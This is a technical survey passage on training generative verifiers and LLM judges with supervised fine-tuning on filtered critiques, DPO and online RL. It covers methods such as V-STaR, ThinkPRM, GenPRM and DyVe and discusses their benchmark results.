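To see what flawless critiques would achieve, the researchers used two simple tasks for which a program can write them, sorting words alphabetically and joining the last letters of words. The verifiers were trained on lists of up to four words and came close to the accuracy of a perfect selector on lists of five or six. This suggests that errors in the critiques held back the GSM8K verifier, although checking whether two words are in order is also much easier than checking a math word problem.

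### What the verdict filter lets through

Showing the teacher a correct solution helps it reach the right verdict, but it also makes a right verdict weaker evidence that the critique is sound. The teacher can see that the two final answers differ, write No, and make up a reason.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Critique to Verify*, measured how often the reasons were sound. They also used a reference-guided teacher, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and told it not to mention the reference. After filtering by verdict, they checked 30 critiques from each of two training sets by hand and judged 80% and 77% of them accurate. The samples are small, but they show that some inaccurate critiques pass the filter.

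Their results also show that this kind of training can achieve little on its own. They trained verifiers on 116,000 to 170,000 critiques and used the verifiers to weight the votes of 16 candidate solutions. The table gives overall accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Selection method | 1.5B generator | 7B generator |
|---|---|---|
| One solution, on average | 49.2% | 57.3% |
| Majority voting | 55.7% | 61.8% |
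| *Math-Shepherd* process verifier | 55.8% | 62.0% |
| Verifier after SFT on critiques | 55.5% | 62.2% |
| The same verifier after RL | 58.2% | 63.0% |

After SFT alone, a verifier that wrote 16 critiques of every solution was about as accurate as counting votes. A separate model trained on 50,000 critiques by GPT-4o did no better, at 55.6% and 61.7%, so a weak teacher can't fully explain the result. The problems here are harder than those in GSM8K, and the generators had already gone through RL.

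Judges also reach correct verdicts by luck at test time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined the written reasoning of language models that judged answers after reading arguments about them. For the weaker of its Qwen judges, reviewers flagged between 30% and 75% of the correct rejections as "lucky", meaning that the judge hadn't done the work to justify them. These judges weren't trained with the critique recipe, but a developer who filtered their output only by whether the verdict was correct would keep all of those cases as training examples.

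Two other limits come from the training objective, so better filtering wouldn't remove them. First, the SFT loss weights every token of the teacher's text equally. If a critique has 200 tokens and the verdict has one, 200 of the 201 terms in the loss concern the critique's wording. Second, the verifier learns to miss the errors the teacher misses, and the loss doesn't reward a critique that catches an error in a new way.

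The verifier also never trains on its own mistakes. During training, it predicts each token from text that the teacher wrote. At test time, it continues from its own text, which may contain an early error that the teacher would not have made. It has had no practice recovering from such errors, and training does not penalize it when its own critique leads to the wrong verdict.

### Filtering by further criteria

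One response is to require more of a critique than a correct verdict. *Generative Reward Modeling via Synthetic Criteria Preference Learning* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with SyncPL, a method designed for chat, where the judge compares two replies and human annotators have marked the better one.

The model first lists ten criteria for a good reply, such as accuracy or fluency. For each criterion, it writes two scoring rubrics and applies each one twice, which yields four judgements, each with a pair of scores for the two replies. A consistency rule then discards any judgement that disagrees with the majority of the four or with the human label. A ranking rule favours criteria on which the two replies' scores differ widely, on the assumption that the model is more confident there. The remaining judgements become targets for SFT, and pairs of kept and discarded judgements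 can be used for DPO.

Repetition makes guessing less likely to succeed. Four independent coin flips all match the label one time in 16, compared with one in two for a single flip. But the four judgements come from the same model, so any bias they share can still pass the check. Liang and colleagues found that 60% of their judge's errors on chat examples came from preferring the shorter reply. When comparing answers to a question about who created Superman, for instance, it preferred a single sentence to the paragraph that the annotators had chosen.

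On RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 pairs of replies, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 65.7% before training and 79.3% after learning from critiques by a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. SFT on the filtered judgements brought it to 82.1%. DPO raised that to 83.1%, and a version that combines several criteria in one long critique reached 84.2%. On the reasoning pairs, where the task is closest to verifying solutions, SFT raised accuracy from 79.9% to 83.0%.

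The larger teacher thus contributed far more than the filters did. The 82.1% came from training on two preference datasets together, and using only one of them gave 77.9% or 80.7%. In an early trial, the Llama model got worse when it was trained on its own critiques after ordinary rejection sampling. With the two rules in place, self-training helped in most categories, but the model still scored up to 25.9 points below the one trained on the larger teacher's critiques.

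### Measuring disagreement between critiques

Another response accepts that some critiques will be wrong and tries to detect when. Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, sample ten critiques of a solution step and average the probability $p$ that the step contains an error. They then compute the entropy of the verdict, which they call CoT entropy:

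$$H = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

If all ten critiques confidently agree, $H$ is close to zero. With a nine-to-one split it is about 0.33, and with an even split it reaches its maximum of 0.69.

Ye and colleagues prompted an existing 72-billion-parameter mathematics model without training it, and left fine-tuning to future work. V and colleagues nevertheless list the method among the verifiers trained by SFT and describe it as penalising overconfident predictions.

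Their test used 1,152 steps from PRM800K, of which 129 contained an error. The judge's F1 for finding errors was only 0.40, and its accuracy of 77% was below the 89% it would have reached by calling every step correct. CoT entropy somewhat predicted the judge's mistakes. It was higher for a wrong judgement than for a right one 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers then dropped the most uncertain steps and measured F1 on the rest. Averaged over cut-offs that kept between 30% and 100% of the steps, F1 works out at about 0.50, compared with 0.40 when they dropped steps at random.

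The total uncertainty combines the model's uncertainty after each individual critique with the disagreement among critiques. Disagreement alone flagged mistakes almost as well as the total did, and better than the uncertainty after individual critiques. A verifier's confidence after a single critique is therefore a poor substitute for sampling several.

The entropy is calculated from the averaged score, so it adds nothing when choosing among candidates. It becomes useful when the system has another option, such as declining to answer. Yang and colleagues tried this with the averaged score itself, having their system abstain when the solutions behind the winning answer had a mean score below 0.20. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost one and abstaining scored zero. With the 1.5-billion-parameter verifier trained only by SFT, the system earned 20.5 points per 100 problems, compared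 with 11.0 if it had always answered. The critiques hadn't helped the system pick better answers, but they did help it detect answers that were probably wrong.

### How later work uses the recipe

Some later methods keep SFT and improve the critiques. *SAFE* (2026), which trains a verifier for questions that require combining several pieces of evidence, checks each training example against the evidence. Adding examples that failed this check led the verifier to approve steps that the evidence didn't support. Training first on artificial errors and then on errors that models had actually made worked better than training on the artificial errors alone. This partly answers the objection that the verifier never sees realistic failures, though these are errors in the work it reviews, not in its own critiques. The verifier still outperformed self-checking when a 20-billion-parameter teacher replaced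 the 120-billion-parameter one.

*ScalePRM* (2025) removes the need for known answers. A model critiques the first check of a solution, step by step, then merges the check and the critique into a revised check used for training.

SFT is now more often the first stage of a longer process. Yang and colleagues needed SFT because their base models couldn't write critiques and sometimes repeated the prompt or the solution. RL then provided nearly all the improvement over majority voting. Other developers start from reasoning models and fine-tune them on filtered examples.

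Recent work also rewards the content of the critique. *EnGRICH* (2026) turns human-written critiques into criteria for scoring new ones, and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) rewards similarity to human critiques. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter judge averaged 77.6% on two benchmarks of paired replies after SFT. RL that rewarded only the verdict gave 78.3%, and also supervising the judgements within the critique gave 79.7%.

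## Preference optimisation on right and wrong examples

Supervised fine-tuning keeps the critiques that reach the correct verdict and discards the rest, even though those also took compute to generate. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on both by pairing each critique that reaches the wrong verdict with one that reaches the correct verdict.

Two uses of DPO for verifiers are easy to confuse because they share a loss. V-STaR (Hosseini et al.) trains on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, and ranks candidates by the probability the trained model assigns to their text. *Generative Reward Models* trains on pairs of critiques of the same material, one that led to the right judgement and one that led to the wrong judgement. The trained model writes a critique and then a verdict, as it would after SFT.

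### The loss and what a pair teaches

Let $y^+$ be the preferred text, $y^-$ the other text and $x$ the prompt. Let $\pi$ be the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the fixed reference copy. The loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

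Each log-ratio measures how much more or less probable a text has become since training began. Both start at zero, which gives a loss of 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the log-ratios have reached +2 for the preferred text and −3 for the other. The margin in the brackets is then 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, $\sigma(0.5)$ is 0.62, and the loss is 0.47.

The constant $\beta$ controls how far the probabilities move before the loss flattens. With $\beta = 1$, the same log-ratios give a margin of 5 and a loss of 0.007, so further training on this pair would change almost nothing.

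One of the V-STaR problems shows what the wrong example adds. Andy walks 50 metres from his house to school, comes back, and then walks to the market, covering 140 metres in all. The task is to find the distance from his house to the market. One sampled solution subtracts both legs of the school trip and correctly answers 40. Another subtracts only one leg and answers 90. SFT on correct solutions would raise the probability of the first but leave out the second, so the model would get no training signal that forgetting the return journey is a mistake. DPO lowers the probability of the second relative to the first. If two solutions share their opening lines, those lines contribute equally to both log-ratios and cancel, so the training signal comes only from the text after they diverge.

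The drawback is that the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −5 and −10 give the same margin of 0.5 as +2 and −3, although in the first case the model has become less likely to write both the correct and the incorrect solution. Consistent with this, the V-STaR verifiers' own accuracy at solving GSM8K problems began to fall after a small number of updates, while their accuracy at choosing among 64 solutions rose sharply within 2,000 updates. The fall doesn't matter if the model only ranks solutions, but it rules out using the same model as the generator.

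DPO also needs at least one correct and one incorrect solution for each problem. If 10 of 16 sampled solutions are correct, they can form 60 pairs with the six incorrect ones. If all 16 are correct, or all 16 are incorrect, the problem provides no pairs.

### Pairs of solutions in V-STaR

V-STaR extends STaR, an earlier method that repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own correct solutions. Hosseini and colleagues started from the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of LLaMA2 for mathematics and CodeLLaMA for programming. In each round, they sampled 16 solutions to every training problem and checked the final answers or ran test cases. They added the correct solutions to the generator's training data and all solutions to the verifier's, then retrained the generator from the original base model. After three rounds, they trained the final verifier with DPO on pairs from the accumulated data.

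Repeating the sampling gives the verifier harder examples, because a better generator writes more convincing wrong solutions.

The researchers trained on GSM8K and on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. With 64 candidates per problem, V-STaR was 6 to 17 percentage points more accurate than earlier self-improvement and verification methods in mathematics, and 4 to 12 points more accurate in programming. Part of this gain comes from extra computation at test time, because the earlier self-improvement methods gave only one answer. The three-round version also beat a fairer baseline, a one-round V-STaR that samples the same total of 48 solutions per training problem, so spreading the sampling over several rounds helped. A fourth round on MBPP added only 0.3 points.

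The models also did well on tasks outside their training data, but the mathematics test was narrow. It contained 150 problems from the easiest level of MATH, all with plain numbers as answers.

To measure best-of-64 accuracy, the researchers sampled 128 solutions per problem. Drawing random groups of 64 would give a noisy estimate, so they calculated the average over every possible group. Rank $N$ solutions by verifier score, with the highest at rank 1, and let $c_j$ be 1 if the solution at rank $j$ is correct and 0 otherwise. The average accuracy over all groups of $k$ is then

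$$A_k = \sum_{j=1}^{N-k+1} c_j\,\frac{\binom{N-j}{k-1}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

The solution at rank $j$ wins a group when the other $k-1$ members all rank below it, and the fraction is the share of groups it wins. Suppose there are ten solutions and those ranked first, third, fourth, sixth and eighth are correct. A correct solution wins 143 of the 210 possible groups of four, so best-of-4 accuracy is 68%.

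Accuracy levelled off at about 16 candidates. On GSM8K, V-STaR was far better than majority voting up to 64 candidates, but its lead shrank slightly after that. Weighting the votes by verifier score did not help. Using a verifier in each round to choose which correct solutions to keep for training did not help either, although the researchers tried this only on MBPP.

### Pairs of critiques

*Generative Reward Models* trains judges to compare two replies and pick the better one. The paper starts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, has the model critique each pair of replies, and sorts the critiques by whether the verdict matches the label. It trains one judge with SFT on the critiques with correct verdicts, and another with DPO on critiques with correct and incorrect verdicts. Both go through three rounds of training, each using critiques from the latest model on a new third of the data.

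The two training sets were UltraFeedback, which has 61,000 pairs of replies to general instructions, and UltraInteract, which covers mathematics, code and logic. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs from each training set and on RewardBench, whose pairs come from other sources. Each judge's verdict was the majority vote over 32 critiques.

| Judge | UltraFeedback | RewardBench, after UltraFeedback | UltraInteract | RewardBench, after UltraInteract |
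|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 67.8% | 77.8% | 68.8% | 77.8% |
| SFT on its own correct critiques | 67.4% | 77.1% | 80.1% | 72.0% |
| SFT on critiques written with the label in view | 73.2% | 69.5% | 90.8% | 58.2% |
| DPO on its own correct and incorrect critiques | 73.9% | 81.9% | 90.2% | 79.2% |

On UltraFeedback, SFT barely changed the judge's accuracy, which went from 67.75% to 67.4%, probably because SFT on a model's own successes mostly reinforces what it already does. DPO reached 73.9%, about the same as judges trained to output a score or a choice without a critique. SFT did help on UltraInteract, where it raised accuracy by 11 points, compared with 21 for DPO.

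The critiques written with the label in view came from a model that was told which reply was better and asked to explain why. On pairs like those in training, the judge trained on these critiques with SFT did as well as one trained with DPO, but on RewardBench it did worse than it had before any training. The researchers suspect that the critiques differed too much from what the model would write on its own. Accuracy on UltraFeedback was only 62.6% when they used GPT-4's critiques for all three rounds, but 71.7% when they used GPT-4's critiques for the first round and the model's own for the next two.

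*Generative Verifiers* also gives the teacher a hint, but the hint is a correct solution rather than the verdict. Its verifiers still transferred from GSM8K to MATH, so hints don't always prevent generalisation.

Critiques helped most on unfamiliar reasoning tasks. On held-out UltraInteract pairs, the judges that wrote no critique scored about 94%, higher than the DPO judge's 90.2%. On RewardBench's reasoning pairs, the best of these judges fell to 70.8%, and a classifier that scored each reply separately did worse than chance. The DPO judge scored 87.2% on the same pairs, compared with 76.6% for the untrained model. On the other RewardBench categories, it scored 75.0%, slightly below the untrained model's 78.0%. The size of its overall gain on RewardBench is uncertain because the paper reports the untrained judge's score as 77.8% in one passage and 75.2% in another.

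The UltraFeedback labels record preferences rather than correctness. One of the paper's examples asks for two species that live in the ocean. One reply names a dolphin and a shark, and the other names sharks, whales and dolphins. Neither is wrong about where these animals live, but the first is labelled as better because it gives two, as requested. The untrained judge chose the longer list for its detail. The researchers say they aim to match human preferences, but UltraFeedback's ratings are "scaled AI feedback", according to the title of its paper. The gain on this dataset shows that a judge can learn a standard of preference, but it is only indirect evidence about whether a judge can learn to find errors in solutions.

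### The dispute over DPO verifiers

Hosseini and colleagues also compared a DPO verifier with an outcome classifier trained on the same solutions, and found that the DPO verifier worked better. On GSM8K, the classifier could not make good use of more than four candidates. On MBPP, it was worse than the DPO verifier when there were more than 16 candidates.

In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang and colleagues trained DPO verifiers on pairs of solutions in the same way and found them weaker than even the generative verifier that wrote no critique. That verifier performed about as well as the classifier, so DPO can't have had much advantage over it, if any.

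The quality of the classifiers is a more likely cause of the difference than unfamiliarity with DPO, because Arian Hosseini, V-STaR's first author, was responsible for both the DPO and the classifier baselines in *Generative Verifiers*. For V-STaR, Hosseini and colleagues trained their classifier with LoRA, which updates a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and they limited their claim about DPO to that setting. Zhang and colleagues searched over six learning rates, three weight-decay values and four dropout values for theirs. The classifier that Cobbe and colleagues had trained on GSM8K kept improving up to 400 candidates, so a classifier that stalls at four was probably poorly trained. V-STaR's result is therefore weak evidence that DPO beats a good classifier.

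The candidate solutions also came from different sources. V-STaR's verifiers scored solutions from a generator built on the same base model. On GSM8K, Zhang and colleagues used Gemma verifiers to score solutions from Gemini. A solution's probability depends on its wording as well as its correctness, so an unfamiliar style could lower the score of a correct solution. Style can't be the whole explanation, because DPO also did worse on the word-sorting and last-letter tasks, where Gemma-2B both generated and scored the solutions.

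The two groups explain their results differently. Hosseini and colleagues argue that DPO combines the two parts of Cobbe and colleagues' training objective. Staying close to the reference model stands in for language modelling, and preferring the correct solution stands in for classification. Zhang and colleagues point to earlier findings that using the same probabilities to write solutions and to judge them causes "erroneous extrapolation and degradation in learned representations". The loss of solving ability in V-STaR's verifiers fits the second explanation, though neither paper tests its explanation directly.

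Training also differs from use, because the loss trains the ratio of two probabilities, while both groups ranked solutions by the trained model's probability alone. Zhang and colleagues tried ranking by the ratio, but it selected solutions less well. However, the probability alone tends to favour short solutions because it shrinks with every token.

This dispute concerns only pairs of solutions. It doesn't undercut the results for critique pairs, where the judge still writes out its checking.

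### Whether online RL has displaced DPO

Most recent work on judges favours online RL, which samples new critiques from the model as it trains. DPO usually learns from a fixed set of pairs, which may grow less similar to the model's own critiques as training continues. But in direct comparisons, the advantage of online RL varies with model size and starting point.

In *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2025) tried both methods on judges of chat replies. They first fine-tuned the judge on 707 examples with reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. For DPO, they also trained a critic model that receives a verdict and writes reasoning to support it. The critic wrote the negative example, an argument for the wrong verdict, when the judge was right, and the positive example, an argument for the correct verdict, when the judge was wrong. The loss was the DPO term plus an SFT term on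 the positive example.

| Training | Llama-3-8B on RewardBench | Qwen2.5-7B on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 77.4% |
| SFT on correct reasoning | 74.8% | 79.8% |
| DPO with SFT term, pairs sampled from the judge | 81.2% | 81.7% |
| DPO with SFT term, pairs completed by the critic | 83.2% | 83.3% |
| DPO alone, pairs completed by the critic | 81.2% | 82.5% |
| Online RL (GRPO) | 84.1% | 85.3% |

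Adding wrong examples to the training improved accuracy more than moving from DPO to online RL did, especially for Llama. Whether DPO or online RL scored higher depended on the initial fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues normally kept only the closing explanation from each DeepSeek-R1 text. When they kept the full reasoning, the Llama judge reached 81.4% with DPO and only 78.7% with GRPO, the online RL method. Repeating DPO for three rounds left accuracy unchanged at 83.2% on this dataset but raised it from 77.3% to 78.9% on another.

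Whitehouse and colleagues compared their GRPO-trained judge, J1, with EvalPlanner, an earlier judge trained with two rounds of DPO on the same 22,000 synthetic pairs. With 8 billion parameters, J1 scored 59.8% on the PPE benchmark and EvalPlanner scored 54.1%, slightly below the untrained model's 55.5%. With 70 billion parameters, J1 scored 69.6% on PPE and EvalPlanner 67.9%, but EvalPlanner was slightly ahead on RewardBench, with 93.8% to J1's 93.3%.

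Besides the algorithm, the two judges differed in their prompts, and only J1 received each pair of replies in both orders. In separate tests on the 8-billion-parameter model, changing the prompt or the ordering shifted accuracy on the correctness half of PPE by less than a point, so these two differences probably account for little of the gap.

The most controlled comparison is in *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026). Its verifiers read two to five programs, reason about them, and pick the one that passes every test. The researchers trained reasoning models of three sizes, using the same number of updates for every method. Averaged over four test sets, GRPO beat DPO by 23.3 points with 1.5 billion parameters but only 6.7 points with 14 billion. The smaller DPO verifier did worse than random choice, largely because only 43% of its outputs contained a readable answer.

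Venkatkrishna and colleagues also separated the value of fresh samples from that of wrong ones by testing a third method, RAFT, which sampled new judgements throughout training but learned only from the correct ones. RAFT trailed GRPO by about 12.6 points at every model size. At 14 billion parameters, DPO therefore did better than RAFT, even though it learned from old samples, which included mistakes. At 1.5 billion parameters, RAFT did better than DPO.

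At the largest size, GRPO also cost 5.2 times as much as DPO, even counting the cost of creating DPO's pairs. DPO was about as accurate as GRPO (67.6% versus 66.8%) on a test set where every wrong program passed at least 70% of its tests. GRPO's lead came from the other sets, which included stronger generators and programs altered to mislead the verifier.

Developers often accept higher compute requirements. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains judges with SFT and GRPO. For its reasoning judges, the best SFT runs took roughly 160 to 240 GPU-hours, and the best GRPO runs took roughly 640 to 1,280.

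## Fine-tuning reasoning models on filtered checking traces

Most of the verifiers trained on written critiques so far began as ordinary language models, so training had to teach them how to check a solution. Reasoning models already stop to recalculate and correct themselves as they write. A developer might therefore hope to get a process verifier by prompting one, without step labels or training.

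### What goes wrong without training

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, tried this with four open reasoning models. Three were R1-Distill-Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, trained on reasoning text written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The fourth was QwQ-32B-Preview, from Alibaba's Qwen team. Each model critiqued 2,000 solutions from the two hardest parts of ProcessBench and had to end each critique with yes or no.

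Many outputs contained no readable verdict. Sometimes a model solved the problem from scratch instead of checking the given solution, probably because of its original training. Sometimes it repeated itself, or kept trying new approaches until it ran out of tokens. When the 14-billion-parameter model judged correctly, it usually finished within 3,000 tokens. Its wrong or missing judgements were spread more evenly over all lengths, apart from a sharp peak between 7,000 and 8,000 tokens.

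In one case, the problem was to evaluate the endless fraction 1 + 1/(1 + 2/(1 + 1/(1 + 2/(1 + …)))). The model correctly identified that step 6 of the 16-step solution had multiplied out an equation wrongly, and it could have answered "no" there. Instead it went on to solve the problem itself and correctly got √2. It then wrongly estimated the fraction numerically as 2.414, and kept trying to reconcile the two values without making progress.

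A readable verdict could also be inconsistent with the critique before it. On a geometry solution, the same model criticized three of the five steps, called one of them "hand-wavy", and then accepted the solution "with some reservations".

Changing a few words in the instructions moved F1 by up to 3 to 4 points, and changing the requested format moved it much more. On problems from OlympiadBench, one of the two hard parts, QwQ scored 50.6 when asked for a single yes or no, 65.4 when asked to name the first wrong step before its verdict, and 40.1 when asked to label every step, compared with 39.1 for random guessing.

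Not every reasoning model fails in these ways. In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) prompted o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, without further training and reported an average ProcessBench F1 of 87.9, higher than any of the verifiers they trained.

### The ThinkPRM recipe

Khalifa and colleagues fixed most of the problems with a small amount of SFT, and called the resulting verifiers ThinkPRM. They took human-labelled solutions from PRM800K and prompted QwQ-32B-Preview to critique each step, mark it correct or incorrect, and stop at the first incorrect one. They sampled four critiques of each solution and kept only those where a program could read a label for every step, all the labels matched the human ones, and the text had at most 4,096 tokens.

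They stopped at 1,000 critiques, split almost evenly between correct and incorrect solutions. The critiques average 1,037 tokens and contain about 8,000 step labels in total, of which only 625 mark an error. They also deleted any text after the last step label from the training targets.

Fine-tuning on this set took 1.5 hours for the 14-billion-parameter model and 4.5 hours for QwQ, on one A100 GPU. At test time, the verifier generates a critique of up to 8,192 tokens. The system then appends the question "Is the solution correct?" and uses the relative probability of "yes" as the score.

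| Model | F1 before | F1 after | Unreadable before | Unreadable after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5.0 | 76.3 | 51.4% | 1.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.8 | 73.4 | 18.2% | 1.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 72.8 | 87.3 | 13.3% | 2.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6 | 73.1 | 7.9% | 15.1% |

The table gives results on the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench. The scores appear to measure the yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution, which is easier than the benchmark's usual task of finding the first wrong step. The "before" scores also come from the single yes-or-no prompt. With the prompt that asks for the first wrong step, the untrained 14-billion-parameter model scored 77.7, so changing the prompt alone would have provided about a third of its 14.5-point gain. QwQ produced more unreadable outputs after training. The researchers attribute this to LoRA, which they used to save compute,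 and expect that training all the weights would help.

Checking step labels reduces the number of critiques that pass by luck, because random guesses would match nine step labels only once in 512 attempts. When Khalifa and colleagues applied the process to more of PRM800K, 65,000 critiques passed the step-label filter and 128,000 passed a filter that checked only the final judgement. The 1.5-billion-parameter verifier trained on the larger set was clearly worse at guiding beam search than the one trained on the smaller set.

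### Comparison with a classifier

For comparison, the researchers trained a discriminative verifier from the same base model on all of PRM800K, which has about 712,000 step labels on 98,000 solutions. ThinkPRM beat it by up to 8 F1 points on ProcessBench. In beam search on 100 MATH problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter ThinkPRM beat its discriminative counterpart by about five points. When selecting among finished solutions to the same problems, the 14-billion-parameter version matched or beat its counterpart at every number of candidates, with most of the benefit on harder problems.

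ThinkPRM also did better than the classifier outside mathematics, although both had trained only on mathematics. It led by 8% on physics questions from GPQA and by 4.5% on programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The samples are small, so these leads amount to about seven of 86 physics questions and about nine of 200 programming problems. The physics lead appears at 32 candidates, where the classifier's accuracy dropped sharply. Training on the 65,000 critiques instead of 1,000 improved results on MATH but lowered them somewhat outside mathematics.

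*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives more reason for caution. It rebuilt the recipe with critiques by QwQ-32B and compared the resulting generative process verifier with classifiers and generative outcome verifiers. The generative verifiers again did best in mathematics. But when training and testing covered 14 subject areas, the generative process verifier wasn't competitive, and the generative outcome verifier was the most reliable.

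Lee and colleagues blame long solutions and noisy step labels generated by a language model. A verifier that stops at the first mistake gives no credit to a solution that later recovers from it. The filter adds to the problem by favouring short solutions. If a teacher agrees with each label 95% of the time, a critique of a five-step solution has a 77% chance of passing, but a critique of a twenty-step solution has only a 36% chance. ThinkPRM's filter has the same bias, though its human labels should weaken the bias.

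Khalifa and colleagues also tested whether longer checking helps. After the first critique, they added a phrase such as "Let me double check" and let the model continue, for up to four rounds in all. On 200 hard problems, ThinkPRM used the extra tokens better than the same model without fine-tuning, whose F1 fell beyond 16,000 tokens. At the same token budget, ThinkPRM was 7.2% ahead, and it beat the classifier by 15 F1 points. But sampling several separate critiques and averaging their scores worked about as well as extending one, or slightly better. Eight critiques were little better than four.

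Longer checking can't undo every early mistake ThinkPRM makes, because once it has marked a step wrong, it is more likely to mark later steps wrong too. Its scores also cluster near 0 and 1, which makes them poor estimates of the probability that a solution is correct.

### What "1% of the labels" leaves out

The paper's headline claim is that ThinkPRM needs only 1% of the labels in PRM800K, and V and colleagues stress that it beat models trained on over 100 times more human-labelled data. The 1% figure is right, since 8,000 labels is 1.1% of 712,000, but human labels are only one of the inputs.

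The count excludes labels that the researchers used to reject critiques, but this omission is probably small. If they sampled four critiques for each of the 98,000 solutions to get their larger set of 65,000 accepted critiques, about one in six passed. At that rate, 1,000 accepted critiques would require labels on roughly 1,500 solutions, or about 14,000 steps, which is only 2% of the dataset.

Counting step labels also leaves out the teacher's contribution, which is a much larger omission. The classifier learns one bit from each label, while ThinkPRM also learns from about a million tokens of QwQ's reasoning. QwQ could write that text only because of its own expensive training. The student's prior training matters too. The classifier and ThinkPRM start from the same reasoning model, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but the classifier can't make full use of that model's training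 because it doesn't write out any reasoning.

The labels still contributed more than their number suggests. QwQ wrote the critiques using the prompt that asks for a label on every step, and with that prompt it scored barely above chance on the hardest problems. PRM800K's problems are easier, but the filter was still selecting good critiques from an unreliable source. The 14-billion-parameter student was also a better judge than its teacher before training, so it probably learned less about mathematics than about how to check each step once and then stop.

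The 1% figure thus fairly describes how much human labelling a developer needs if they already have capable reasoning models. It doesn't show that written checking extracts 100 times more from each label. Testing this would require also training the classifier on the teacher's judgements of unlabelled solutions.

### Three variants

Like ThinkPRM, three other verifiers combine a teacher, a filter and the SFT loss, but they differ in where the labels come from or what the critique contains. GenPRM adds executable code to the critique. DyVe (Zhong, Li et al., 2025) shortens the easy checks. *ScalePRM* gets its labels without known answers.

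| Verifier | Labels used to filter | Training examples | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkPRM | Human step labels | 1,000 | R1-Distill-Qwen, QwQ-32B-Preview |
| GenPRM | Monte Carlo estimates that QwQ-32B agrees with | 23,000 | R1-Distill, 1.5B to 32B |
| DyVe | Monte Carlo estimates that DeepSeek-V3 agrees with | 117,000 | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B |
| ScalePRM | Majority of 16 checks by Qwen3-32B | 63,000 | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct |

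### GenPRM: checking with code

Zhao and colleagues started from 7,500 MATH problems and estimated each step's success rate by sampling 32 to 128 continuations, using more for harder problems. A step counts as correct if the success rate after it is at least 80% of the rate before it. A step that lowers the rate from 60% to 40% is therefore labeled wrong, although it would be correct under the usual hard labels, and a step that lowers it from 10% to 9% is labeled correct. This rule gave a ProcessBench F1 of 75.2, compared with 73.2 for hard labels. Requiring that the rate not fall at all gave 72.3, presumably because sampling noise makes many harmless steps appear to lower it slightly.

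QwQ-32B then wrote an analysis of each step, followed by a short program to test it. The system ran the program and added the output to the text. If the output contradicted the analysis, QwQ usually rechecked the step. The researchers discarded the whole solution if QwQ's judgment of any step differed from the Monte Carlo label, which removed about 51% of the data. The verifier learns to write both the analysis and the program, and the system also runs its programs at test time.

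The 7-billion-parameter GenPRM scored 75.2 with one check of each step and 80.5 with eight. A discriminative process verifier with 72 billion parameters, trained on about 344,000 examples, scored 78.3. A version of GenPRM trained on the same data to answer only Yes or No scored 60.0.

Most of the gain came from the written analysis. With eight checks, training on both the analysis and the code gave 80.5, compared with 78.8 for the analysis alone and 69.6 for the code alone. When the full model wrote programs but didn't run them, it scored 79.9, so running them added 0.6 points.

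The critiques also helped generators revise their solutions. After three rounds of revision guided by GenPRM, the average accuracy of two generators on four benchmarks rose from 45.7% to 51.5%. With critiques from a reasoning model of the same size that had not been fine-tuned for checking, it reached 47.2%.

### DyVe: learning when a short check is enough

Zhong and colleagues collected 1.2 million solutions with noisy Monte Carlo labels. They used DeepSeek-V3, a large general model, to confirm where the first error was, dropped about half the data, and balanced the rest. A reasoning model then went through the remaining solutions step by step. The training target is a single "+" for a clearly correct step and a full analysis for an uncertain one.

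Training on these targets with ordinary cross-entropy loss teaches DyVe both how to check a step and how long to take. At test time, DyVe checks one step at a time, writes between one and 8,192 tokens for each, and stops at the first step it rejects. A mistaken "+" ends the check of that step without any reasoning that might have exposed the error. FlexiVe, from *Solve-Detect-Verify* (2025), instead learns to switch between fast and slow checking through RL.

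| ProcessBench part | Untrained base model | DyVe |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.3 | 68.5 |
| MATH | 38.8 | 58.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 29.9 | 49.0 |
| Omni-MATH | 32.1 | 47.2 |

The same base model scored 72.8 on OlympiadBench in the yes-or-no test by Khalifa and colleagues, but here it had to find the first wrong step.

Without filtering, the trained model scored 34.7 on MATH and 11.2 on Omni-MATH, worse than before training. With filtering, it scored 56.0 and 37.7. The rest of the improvement came from marking which steps needed a longer analysis. DyVe was also faster than the untrained model. When selecting among eight solutions to each MATH problem, it beat majority voting and a version that used only the short checks.

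### ScalePRM: labels from repeated checking

*ScalePRM*'s most accurate method labels each step of a solution by majority vote. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems, and Qwen3-32B checked every solution 16 times without seeing the answer. For each solution, the researchers randomly picked one of the checks that agreed with the majority on every step and used it for SFT.

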